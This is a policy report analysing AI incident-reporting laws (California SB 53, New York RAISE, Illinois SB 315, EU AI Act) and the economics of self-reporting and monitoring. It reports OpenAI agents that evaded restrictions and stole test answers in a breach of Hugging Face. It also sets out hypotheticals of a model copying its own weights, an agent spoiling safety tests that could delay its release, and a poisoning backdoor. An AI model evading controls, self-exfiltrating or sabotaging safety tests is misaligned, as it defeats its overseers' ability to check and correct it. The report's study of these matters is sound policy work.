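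California's total may not include the best-known incident of the year, the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. In hospital terms, the event was captured, but the rules did not cover it. Singer and colleagues say California still has to make sure that government gets enough information on serious incidents.

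There also seems to be no public count of reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. The Commission has received at least one report, from OpenAI, about its agents' use of the German wiki.

California's first total will be hard to interpret. If it is three, and developers notice 35% of incidents and report 33% of those, as in the 2018 hospital sample, there would have been about 25 reportable events. At the wildlife rate, there would have been three or four. Nobody yet knows which is closer, and a larger total the following year would not settle it, because it could mean more harm or better reporting. Hospital administrators told the inspector general that they had the same difficulty with their own figures.

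In cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, according to a figure cited by Sidhu and colleagues. This is the nearest thing to a measurement for AI. It is evidence of gaps in automated monitoring, but it doesn't measure how many incidents companies withheld from authorities.

Sidhu and colleagues also find that AI, unlike aviation, has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looked at how 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI by the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it could have missed private arrangements between companies and governments.

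### Insiders who speak up

If a company knows about an incident and decides to keep quiet, an employee may be the only person who can tell anyone else. Research on fraud gives some idea of how often employees do so. For its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected 1,921 cases that its members had investigated around the world. Tips exposed 43% of them, about three times as many as internal audits, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

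Employees play a smaller part in exposing large corporate frauds. Before their study of Arthur Andersen's clients, Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The ACFE's cases include many thefts by junior staff, whom colleagues can report to a manager much more easily than they can report the manager.

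Both figures are shares of exposed frauds, so they don't show how likely an employee who knows of a fraud is to report it. The research on Andersen's clients suggests that most corporate fraud stays hidden despite all these potential whistleblowers.

People who speak up often suffer for it. Among the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. Money may help make up for this. Under American law, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of what the government recovers, and this covers much healthcare fraud because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study but only 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

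SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation but does not reward them. As ZwillGen explains, it covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger public health or safety, or that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

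The protection applies only to a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and finds evidence of stolen weights might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a company that doesn't disclose an incident below the reporting threshold may not be breaking any law.

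OpenAI employees reportedly knew about the agents' posts on the German wiki for weeks before outsiders revealed them. An employee who wanted to tell the state would have had to decide whether thousands of messages on an obscure website amounted to a danger to public safety. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and an employee who judged wrongly could lose their job. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, which should at least show whether anyone is using the law.

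People outside the company can submit reports through the emergency office's portal, as the volunteers who traced the agents across other websites could have done. But under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, the office "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public, so it has no duty to read an outsider's warning about an incident that the developer has missed or kept quiet.

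## What must AI developers report today, and when does the clock start?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, both similar to California's SB 53, take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In Europe, the AI Act separately requires developers to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers them one way to comply.

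### Which incidents count in the three states?

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also share one definition of a critical safety incident (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Its four clauses appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, and almost word for word in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

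| Clause | What it covers | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes, apparently on a very large scale |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

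A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

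None of the clauses mentions training-data poisoning. Training on poisoned data modifies a model's weights, but the developer runs the training, so it would be hard to argue that the modification is unauthorised. The weights clause also requires an injury.

The exact wording of the weights clause, "results in death or bodily injury", matters because summaries of it differ. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give the condition as "death, bodily injury, or property damage" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a companion to their paper on escalation criteria. That is close to a second definition, in SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not affect what the company must report. If criminals used stolen weights to empty a few thousand bank accounts and nobody was hurt, the theft would fit the whistleblower definition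 but would not trigger a report under the weights clause.

It may also matter whether the model or a human copied the weights. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would have evaded its developer's control, and SB 53 counts intangible property as property. A lawyer could therefore try to use the catastrophe clause, but would have to show that the copying caused more than $1 billion in loss even though the developer still had the originals. This argument isn't available when a human steals the weights, because the model hasn't evaded its developer's control.

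New York and Illinois also copied California's 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this rule does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because such a theft is not a critical safety incident. The rule would not clearly apply even if a developer learned that terrorists had stolen its weights and planned to use them the next day. A California court might read the rule more broadly, since SB 53 requires a liberal interpretation, and most developers would surely call the police anyway.

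### When does the clock start?

California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, which SB 53 does not define, so a developer could argue that it has discovered nothing until it finishes investigating.

New York leaves less room for that argument. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it did. The second test depends on what the developer knows, so the clock can start before it reaches a conclusion. If the security team finds an extortion note quoting the stolen files and a log of a full transfer to an unknown address, managers cannot delay the deadline by declining to call it a theft.

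New York's two starting points can fall weeks apart, and the section does not specify that the earlier one governs. A developer might claim that the 72 hours start at its own determination. That reading would make the reasonable-belief test nearly pointless, so a court would probably reject it. Illinois also allows 72 hours but avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

Neither test starts the clock for a developer that has a record of a theft but has never read it. The nearest thing to a duty to look is SB 53's requirement that any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights and identifies critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow its own framework. A company that promised to review its access logs every week and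 then didn't would be in violation. But developers write their own frameworks, and it would be hard to prove that a developer had broken a promise of only "appropriate monitoring."

### The wider triggers that lawmakers dropped

Earlier drafts in California and New York covered some thefts that had injured nobody. A draft of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 covered any unauthorised access to a frontier developer's model weights, and any modification or exfiltration of them. Legislators later added the requirement of death or bodily injury. The whistleblower definition, which also includes property damage, looks like a leftover from an intermediate draft.

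The New York legislature passed its original version of RAISE in June 2025. That version counted theft, unauthorised access and escape of model weights as "safety incidents" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. People would have argued over that condition, but an event could have met it before anyone was harmed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, describes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* how these amendments brought the law closer to California's.

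The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test. New York therefore still requires developers to report quickly on suspicion, but for weight theft they must now also suspect an injury. Illinois copied both the deadline and the test.

### What Europe requires

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

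- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

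The Code of Practice is more specific. Under Measure 9.3, a developer that has signed the Code must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of the weights. It must report even without proof if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the breach. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a two-day deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers have longer to report a death (ten days) and most other serious harms (15 days).

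The Code also comes closer than the state laws to acknowledging that developers may miss incidents. According to a recital in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer becomes aware of an incident. Measure 9.1 therefore calls for developers to check outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. This duty is modest, and those sources are more likely to reveal misuse of a chatbot than a covert theft. Measure 9.2 lists what a report must contain, including the chain of events and the resulting harm. Measure 9.4 requires developers to keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but a developer could still delete an access log after 90 days if nobody had connected it with an incident.

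It is unclear whether the five-day rule covers a theft that has caused no further harm. The Code names exfiltration of weights, which suggests that it does. But the Code exists to help developers comply with the Act, and the Act's definition requires one of the four harms. A developer could also argue that a model stolen on a hard drive had no "involvement" in causing the breach. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The rule probably does cover such a theft, because naming exfiltration would otherwise have very little effect.

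A hypothetical case shows how far apart the deadlines can fall. A thief copies a model's weights on 1 March 2027. An analyst notices the transfer on 1 July, and by 10 July the developer has good reason to think that the weights were stolen. In November, criminals use the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. On 20 November the police give the developer strong evidence that the attackers used its model, and on 10 December the developer confirms that they did.

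| Rule | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, if it covers the theft alone | 10 July | 15 July |
| New York and Illinois | 20 November | 23 November |
| California, if discovery means confirmation | 10 December | 25 December |

California's slower clock makes its report due 32 days later than New York's. Because of the injury requirement, New York's report is due 131 days later than the Code's. If the patient had survived unharmed, none of the three states would have required a report under the weights clause.

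### Penalties and enforcement

| Rule | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code | None of its own, since it is voluntary |

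For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. California and Illinois require every frontier developer to report, but they can fine only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, for not reporting.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed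 their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody has yet established that either company broke the Act. Uuk summarises an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check what developers tell it. Its signatories, who include several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell, point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

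The United States has no federal equivalent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. If Congress passes a reporting rule, all three state laws let developers follow it instead of the state's rule once the state designates it as at least substantially equivalent.

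### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably not reportable under any of the three states' definitions. Only California's law was in force at the time. The breach had not killed or injured anyone and had done limited financial damage, so only the deception clause could apply. That clause requires a report only if an incident meets all three of its elements. A Californian official later said that the attack had not met the threshold for a report.

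To qualify, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and stole the answers to their test, which might count as deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably met this condition. OpenAI was using a closed environment to test its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and had not designed the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

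Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because a break-in with no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the case for requiring a report is stronger than they allow. The definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. An official who wanted a report could have argued that actual conduct of this kind is good evidence of increased risk.

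Arnold and Llerena also object, more broadly, that the clause makes a developer settle difficult questions before it reports, even though the authorities need the report to help settle them. Whether an agent was deceptive may depend on its instructions, its written reasoning and how it behaved in other tests. Even a compulsory report would have contained little of this evidence, since the state laws require only a few basic facts.

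It is also unclear whether the breach has to be reported in Europe. Küsters, an analyst at the Centre for European Policy, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But the Act's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. Arnold and Llerena also describe only one of the two models involved as unreleased, so the exemption might not cover the other. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could avoid the problem by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment, which is a separate duty under the Act.

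OpenAI filed an EU incident report on its agents' use of the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson warning that such reports are "not just a tick-box". The filing does not settle whether the law required it, since a cautious company may report an incident even if it doesn't think it has to.

### Three harder cases

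The victim of the Hugging Face breach noticed it. The following cases are closer to harms that developers may never detect, although in each one the developer has already done the difficult part by finding some evidence.

In the first case, a developer confirms that somebody has copied its weights, but has no sign that anyone has used the copy. The Code probably requires a report. No state does, and the AI Act probably doesn't either, unless the loss of a valuable secret counts as serious harm to property.

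In another case, a developer finds a backdoor in a model before release and traces it to documents that somebody planted on public websites. Nobody has been harmed. The deception clause fits badly, because the deceiver was the person who planted the documents, and the model may have done nothing to get around its developer's controls. The Code's five-day rule would apply only if that person had planted them through a serious cybersecurity breach, and posting on a public website is not one. The same documents might well be in other developers' training data, so leaving the backdoor unreported could do harm.

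Suspected sabotage is the most difficult case. Suppose an AI agent writes safety tests, and its developer finds that it spoils far more of the tests that could delay its own release than of the others. The deception clause might apply, but the developer would have to decide whether a safety test is one of its "controls or monitoring" and whether the pattern shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In New York or Illinois, the pattern could support a reasonable belief and start the 72-hour clock. In California, the developer could keep investigating until it had ruled out a training accident, which it might never be able to do. The deception clause would not apply if a human employee had spoiled the tests, because it covers only models.

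| Rule | Weights copied, no known use | Backdoor found before release | Suspected sabotage by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Probably not | Possibly, once discovered |
| New York and Illinois | No | Probably not | Possibly, on reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | No | No, unless it leads to a listed harm |
| EU Code | Probably, within five days | Only if planted through a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not, unless the agent also breached security |
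| RAISE as passed in June 2025 (never in force) | Yes, with demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Possibly, as a critical failure of controls | Possibly, on the same condition |

No court has interpreted any of these rules, so these answers are readings of the texts. The states might still learn of the backdoor or the sabotage another way, because large developers must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the summary need not describe a particular event.

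### What the stress test found

Gomez and colleagues applied their own eight criteria to each of their ten incidents to see whether the criteria would have triggered an international response, at which step, and on what evidence. They then varied the details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed. Five incidents qualified for escalation, including a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude and the Pravda network's poisoning of training data, and two qualified for a lower-level alert. The other three qualified for neither, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

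The test showed the value of counting related events together. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image would have fallen below the threshold for severe harm, and the incident met the criteria only because they allow assessors to group events with a common cause. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident" and has no rule for grouping. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. A similar rule would help with sabotage, because 300 safety tests spoiled in the same way are harder to mistake for a bug than one.

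Gomez and colleagues also criticise laws that require reporting only after harm is confirmed. They contrast these with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill. Their own criteria treat weight exfiltration the same way. They describe SB 53's deception clause as the only current trigger that does not require confirmed harm, although the Code's rule on exfiltration is arguably another.

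The paper's results are weaker evidence about the laws than its title might suggest. Gomez and colleagues tested the ten incidents against their own criteria, not against SB 53 or the AI Act, so the results do not show how many incidents each law would miss. Their criticisms of the laws come from reading the texts, and are persuasive mainly because the texts are fairly clear. None of the incidents was a theft of weights, so they have not tested their exfiltration rule on a real case.

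### The case for narrow triggers

One reason for legislators to narrow these laws was the burden of reporting. A duty to report every unauthorised access to weights would cover an engineer who opened a file without completing the right form. If ten developers each had 500 such lapses a year, a state office would receive 5,000 reports, or about 20 every working day. At ten hours of staff time per report, each developer would need roughly three full-time employees to write them. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford that, but the state office could easily overlook the few serious reports. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the same danger for harms that never stop, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on some users, because a reporting trigger that is always met becomes meaningless.

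Narrow triggers can also be more certain. A court can establish whether somebody died far more easily than whether a model was deceptive or an incident increased a risk. Gomez and colleagues similarly complain that a developer can't apply the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights until it works out which laws the clause covers and what a breach of each would look like in its own data. But an injury requirement gives a developer little certainty when weights are stolen, because it usually can't see how they are later used. It could more easily establish that the weights were copied.

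A report can itself be dangerous if it describes a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. California's legislature accepted that making incident reports public might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and all three states exempt the reports from public records laws. Short deadlines can also take up the time of the people trying to contain the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where this is a problem, the law could require a simple notice at first and a fuller report later. That seems better than requiring no report, since a one-line notice of a theft need not reveal how the thief got in.

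The objection that reporting would be too burdensome is strong against a duty to report all unauthorised access. It is much weaker against the narrower rule that Arnold and Llerena favour, which would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. In 2024, RAND knew of only one or two cases in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly. Even if the true number were 50 times higher, a duty to report confirmed or reasonably suspected exfiltration would have produced no more than about 100 reports in total.

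## Does a duty to report discourage companies from looking?

A duty to report every stolen copy of model weights, whether or not the theft caused injury, would cover more of what developers find. It would also give developers a reason not to look, because they would have to report only the thefts they discovered. A company decides both whether to report the events it knows about and whether to search for others. Separating these decisions helps show when a duty to report discourages searching.

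### Reporting a known event

Let *R* be the cost to a company of making a report, including fines, lawsuits, lost customers and managers' time. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes its silence, and *F* the penalty for silence. A company that cares only about money will report if

*R* ≤ *q* × *F*.

If *q* is 2% and *F* is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, the expected penalty is $20,000. The company will report only if doing so costs no more than that. If a report would cost $5 million, *F* must be at least $250 million for the company to report.

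Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out what the state can gain if it chooses *R* itself. In their basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and the state examines a random share of those who have not confessed and fines the guilty. The guilty will confess if confessing costs no more than the expected fine. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the chance of examination is 10%. The state can then charge people who confess the expected fine of $100,000. The act is no more attractive than before, and the state no longer has to examine anyone who confesses. If 300 people in 1,000 committed the act, the state examines 70 people instead of 100.

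The model fits AI developers badly in two respects. It assumes that the state alone determines what someone loses by confessing, but a developer's report might also alarm its investors and customers. It also assumes that everybody knows whether they committed the act, while a developer may not know whether its AI caused harm.

### Searching for an unknown event

For a company that doesn't know, let *p* be the chance that an event has occurred and *d* the chance that a search would find it. *B* is the company's own gain from finding the event, such as the further damage it can prevent, and *C* is the cost of the search. If the company would report whatever it found, searching pays only if

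*p* × *d* × (*B* − *R*) > *C*.

If *R* exceeds *B*, the left side is negative and the company won't search even if searching is free. Better detection tools don't change this, because they lower *C* but also raise *d*, and the company would rather not find anything.

Suppose *p* is 10%, *d* is 50%, *B* is $4 million, *R* is $5 million and *C* is $100,000, and the chance that silence is exposed is still 2%. The invented figures below show how the company would respond to different rules.

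| Rule | Expected net gain from searching | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $100,000 | Searches, fixes what it finds and tells nobody |
| Duty to report, $1 million penalty for silence | $99,000 | Searches, fixes what it finds and conceals it |
| Duty to report, $250 million penalty for silence | −$150,000 | Does not search |
| The same, but immunity cuts the cost of reporting to $1 million | $50,000 | Searches and reports |
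| $250 million penalty for silence, no immunity, and an expected penalty of $200,000 for not searching | $50,000 | Searches and reports |

With the small penalty, concealing an event costs the company only $20,000 on average, so it has almost as much reason to search as it would with no duty to report. The large penalty makes concealment as expensive as reporting, so the company stops searching. The regulator gets no report in either case, but under the large penalty nobody fixes the problem, so a legislature that considered only the first inequality would have made things worse.

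The last row adds an expected penalty for not searching, *N*. The company now searches if

*p* × *d* × (*B* − *R*) + *N* > *C*.

In the example, *N* must exceed $150,000. If the regulator inspects one developer in five each year and imposes a $1 million fine on those that have not searched, *N* is $200,000, which is enough. The same fine had almost no effect on concealment, because a hidden theft may leave nothing to inspect, whereas an inspector can ask to see the record of a search.

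However, a penalty for not searching gives the company a reason to search, but not necessarily to search well. If *R* exceeds *B*, the company does best with a search that finds nothing, as long as the inspector accepts it.

*B* probably differs between the three harms. A developer that finds planted documents before releasing a model can remove them and retrain, so it has much to gain. A developer that finds sabotage can repair its code, but if the agent spoiled safety tests, it may also have to delay a release. A developer that finds weight theft can shut out an intruder who still has access, but it can't recover a copy that has already been taken. The temptation not to look is therefore probably strongest for completed thefts.

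Current American law probably does little to discourage companies from looking for thefts, because they generally don't have to report a theft with no known injury. Removing the injury requirement would discourage them more, so legislators who remove it have reason to add something that makes companies look. The stronger disincentive is a poor reason to keep the requirement, because keeping it leaves the regulator uninformed even when companies do look.

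Companies sometimes search without any legal pressure, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's disclosure raised *p* by showing that such an incident could happen. Publishing the results may also have raised *B* by improving Anthropic's reputation. One search by a company that advertises its concern for safety doesn't show how others would behave, or how Anthropic would have behaved if every finding had carried a heavy penalty.

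### Liability that punishes monitoring

Economists and lawyers studied this problem long before it arose in AI. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines the American rule that makes a company liable for its employees' wrongdoing even if the company tried to prevent it. Monitoring deters some employees, which lowers the company's expected fines. But it also makes the authorities more likely to learn about wrongdoing that still occurs, because they can subpoena the company's records or hear from an employee. If the second effect is larger, monitoring raises the company's expected fines.

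In their example, five employees break the rules if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect each offence with probability 1/5. With monitoring, only three employees break the rules, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2. If the fine for each offence is *F* and monitoring costs *M*, the company expects to pay

5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F* without monitoring, and

3 × 1/2 × *F* + *M* = 1.5*F* + *M* with it.

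No fine is high enough to make this company monitor, and raising the fine gives it more reason not to, even though monitoring would have prevented two of the five offences.

The problem could be worse for a developer watching its AI agents. Employees know that they might lose their jobs, but it is much less clear that the threat of monitoring deters a model. If monitoring prevented none of the five offences, the company would expect to pay 2.5*F* + *M*. But a developer that catches an agent misbehaving can retrain it, which may prevent many later offences and make looking more worthwhile.

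Arlen and Kraakman suggest making the penalty depend on whether the company monitored. Suppose monitoring costs *M*, and a company is fined 2*M* for each offence detected unless it monitored properly, in which case it pays no fine. If the company doesn't monitor, the authorities detect one offence on average, so it expects to pay 2*M*. Monitoring would cost it only *M*, so it monitors.

But a company that is completely forgiven never pays for the harm it causes, so it will take on too much dangerous work and spend too little on kinds of prevention that no court has thought to require. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a high penalty that falls substantially, but not to zero, when a company monitors, investigates and reports. The remaining penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. For a harm of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, that is $2 million.

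Their argument also explains why a company's public promise to monitor may be worth little. If employees believe the promise, only three of the five break the rules, whether or not the company keeps it. The company then expects to pay 1.5*F* + *M* if it monitors, but only 3 × 1/5 × *F* = 0.6*F* if it doesn't, so it does best by announcing a programme and not running it. Employees may work this out, and then the announcement won't deter them either.

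### Can the law reward a search it cannot see?

The Coors Brewing Company carried out an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which would never have known about the emissions otherwise, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to introduce a model in which a company has to investigate a problem before it can fix it, but investigating makes the regulator more likely to find out too.

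They show that ordinary fines lead to too little investigation, for two reasons. First, some of the problems a company finds will cost more to fix than the harm they do, so it won't fix them, and investigating will only get it fined more often. Second, a company undervalues finding even the problems that are worth fixing. Suppose a leak does $1 million of harm, and the regulator will detect it with probability 50% if the company has investigated but only 25% if it has not. A fine of $2 million gives a company that knows about the leak the right incentive to fix it, because the expected fine equals the harm. But a company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $500,000, so it undervalues the investigation by half.

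The solution is to make the expected fine equal the harm in both cases, which here means fining a company $2 million if it investigated and $4 million if it did not. A regulator often can't tell which companies investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico look for evidence that it can observe, such as how it discovered the problem. If the regulator relied on the company's own records, the company had probably investigated.

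Their example assumes that the regulator catches 30% of companies that investigated and 15% of those that did not. Revealing documents play a part in 70% of the first group of cases but only 20% of the second. The regulator should then charge 1⅓ times the harm when it found such documents and eight times the harm when it did not. (The text of the paper gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the sums work only with 1⅓.) The expected fine is

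0.21 × 1⅓ + 0.09 × 8 = 1 times the harm for a company that investigated, and

0.03 × 1⅓ + 0.12 × 8 = 1 times the harm for a company that did not.

Penalties could vary with the source of the evidence, so that investigating doesn't change what a company expects to pay. For AI developers, this would mean a much lower penalty when the evidence of a theft or a rogue agent came from the developer's own monitoring. This approach has the advantage of not relying on the company's honesty about its efforts. But a regulator would need to know how often each kind of evidence turns up, and there have been far too few AI cases to estimate that. A simple discount for evidence from a company's own monitoring would be cruder but more practical.

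### Auditors who cannot tell ignorance from concealment

The models described so far concern wrongdoing by a company or its staff. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, instead model companies that suffer break-ins, which is closer to weight theft. Two companies invest in security, and a breach at one can spread to the other. Each company fails to notice 20% of its own breaches. A regulator audits some companies at random, and an audit always finds any breach. If the company did not report it, the company pays a fine *S* and also bears the disclosure costs *R* that it would have borne if it had reported. A company that knows about a breach therefore reports it if the chance of an audit is at least

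*R* / (*R* + *S*).

When the fine equals the disclosure costs, the regulator must audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so it would have needed at least 40,000 audits. Raising the fine would reduce the number of audits, but the auditor can't tell a company that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it, and fines both.

Honest companies can end up paying all the fines. Suppose there are 100 breaches and the regulator audits half of the companies, which is just enough to make everyone report what they know. The companies notice and report 80 breaches. Audits then find 10 of the other 20, and the regulator fines 10 companies for failing to report breaches they did not know about, even though no company concealed anything.

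Laube and Böhme conclude that such a law benefits society only if breaches spread easily between companies, disclosure is cheap, companies are good at noticing breaches, and the authority turns reports into useful advice. They point out that there was no empirical evidence for the last condition.

The number of audits is less of an obstacle in AI, because there are few frontier developers and a state could afford to audit half of them each year. The assumption that an audit finds every breach is much harder to accept. If an audit found only one hidden theft in ten, a developer that didn't report a theft would have only a 10% chance of being caught, even if the state audited every developer every year.

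The fines on ignorant companies do some good by giving them a reason to improve their detection. The first model can't show this because it holds the rate of missed breaches fixed. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) describes a second model, in which companies choose how to divide their spending between preventing breaches and detecting them. In this model, companies subject to mandatory reporting spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, so a duty to report can also make companies look too hard. Whether it encourages or discourages looking depends largely on whether companies can avoid penalties by staying ignorant.

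### Does leniency lead to more searching?

The best-documented attempt to encourage searching by reducing penalties is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 Audit Policy. A fine under American environmental law has two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules, and the other, the "gravity" component, punishes the company. The EPA waives the whole gravity component if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days (the limit under the 2000 revision), corrects it within 60 days and cooperates. A company that finds a violation in some other way can have 75% of the gravity component waived.

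The EPA publicised how many companies came forward. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, asked what kind of violations these were. They compared 137 cases under the policy, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases the EPA brought through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

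| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found through ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share involving reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any leniency | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases; $527,236 in civil court cases |

One case shows how the total could grow so large. The telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, and 511 of them were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Firefighters may need to know about the acid, but these violations were not the secret emissions that the EPA most wanted to find.

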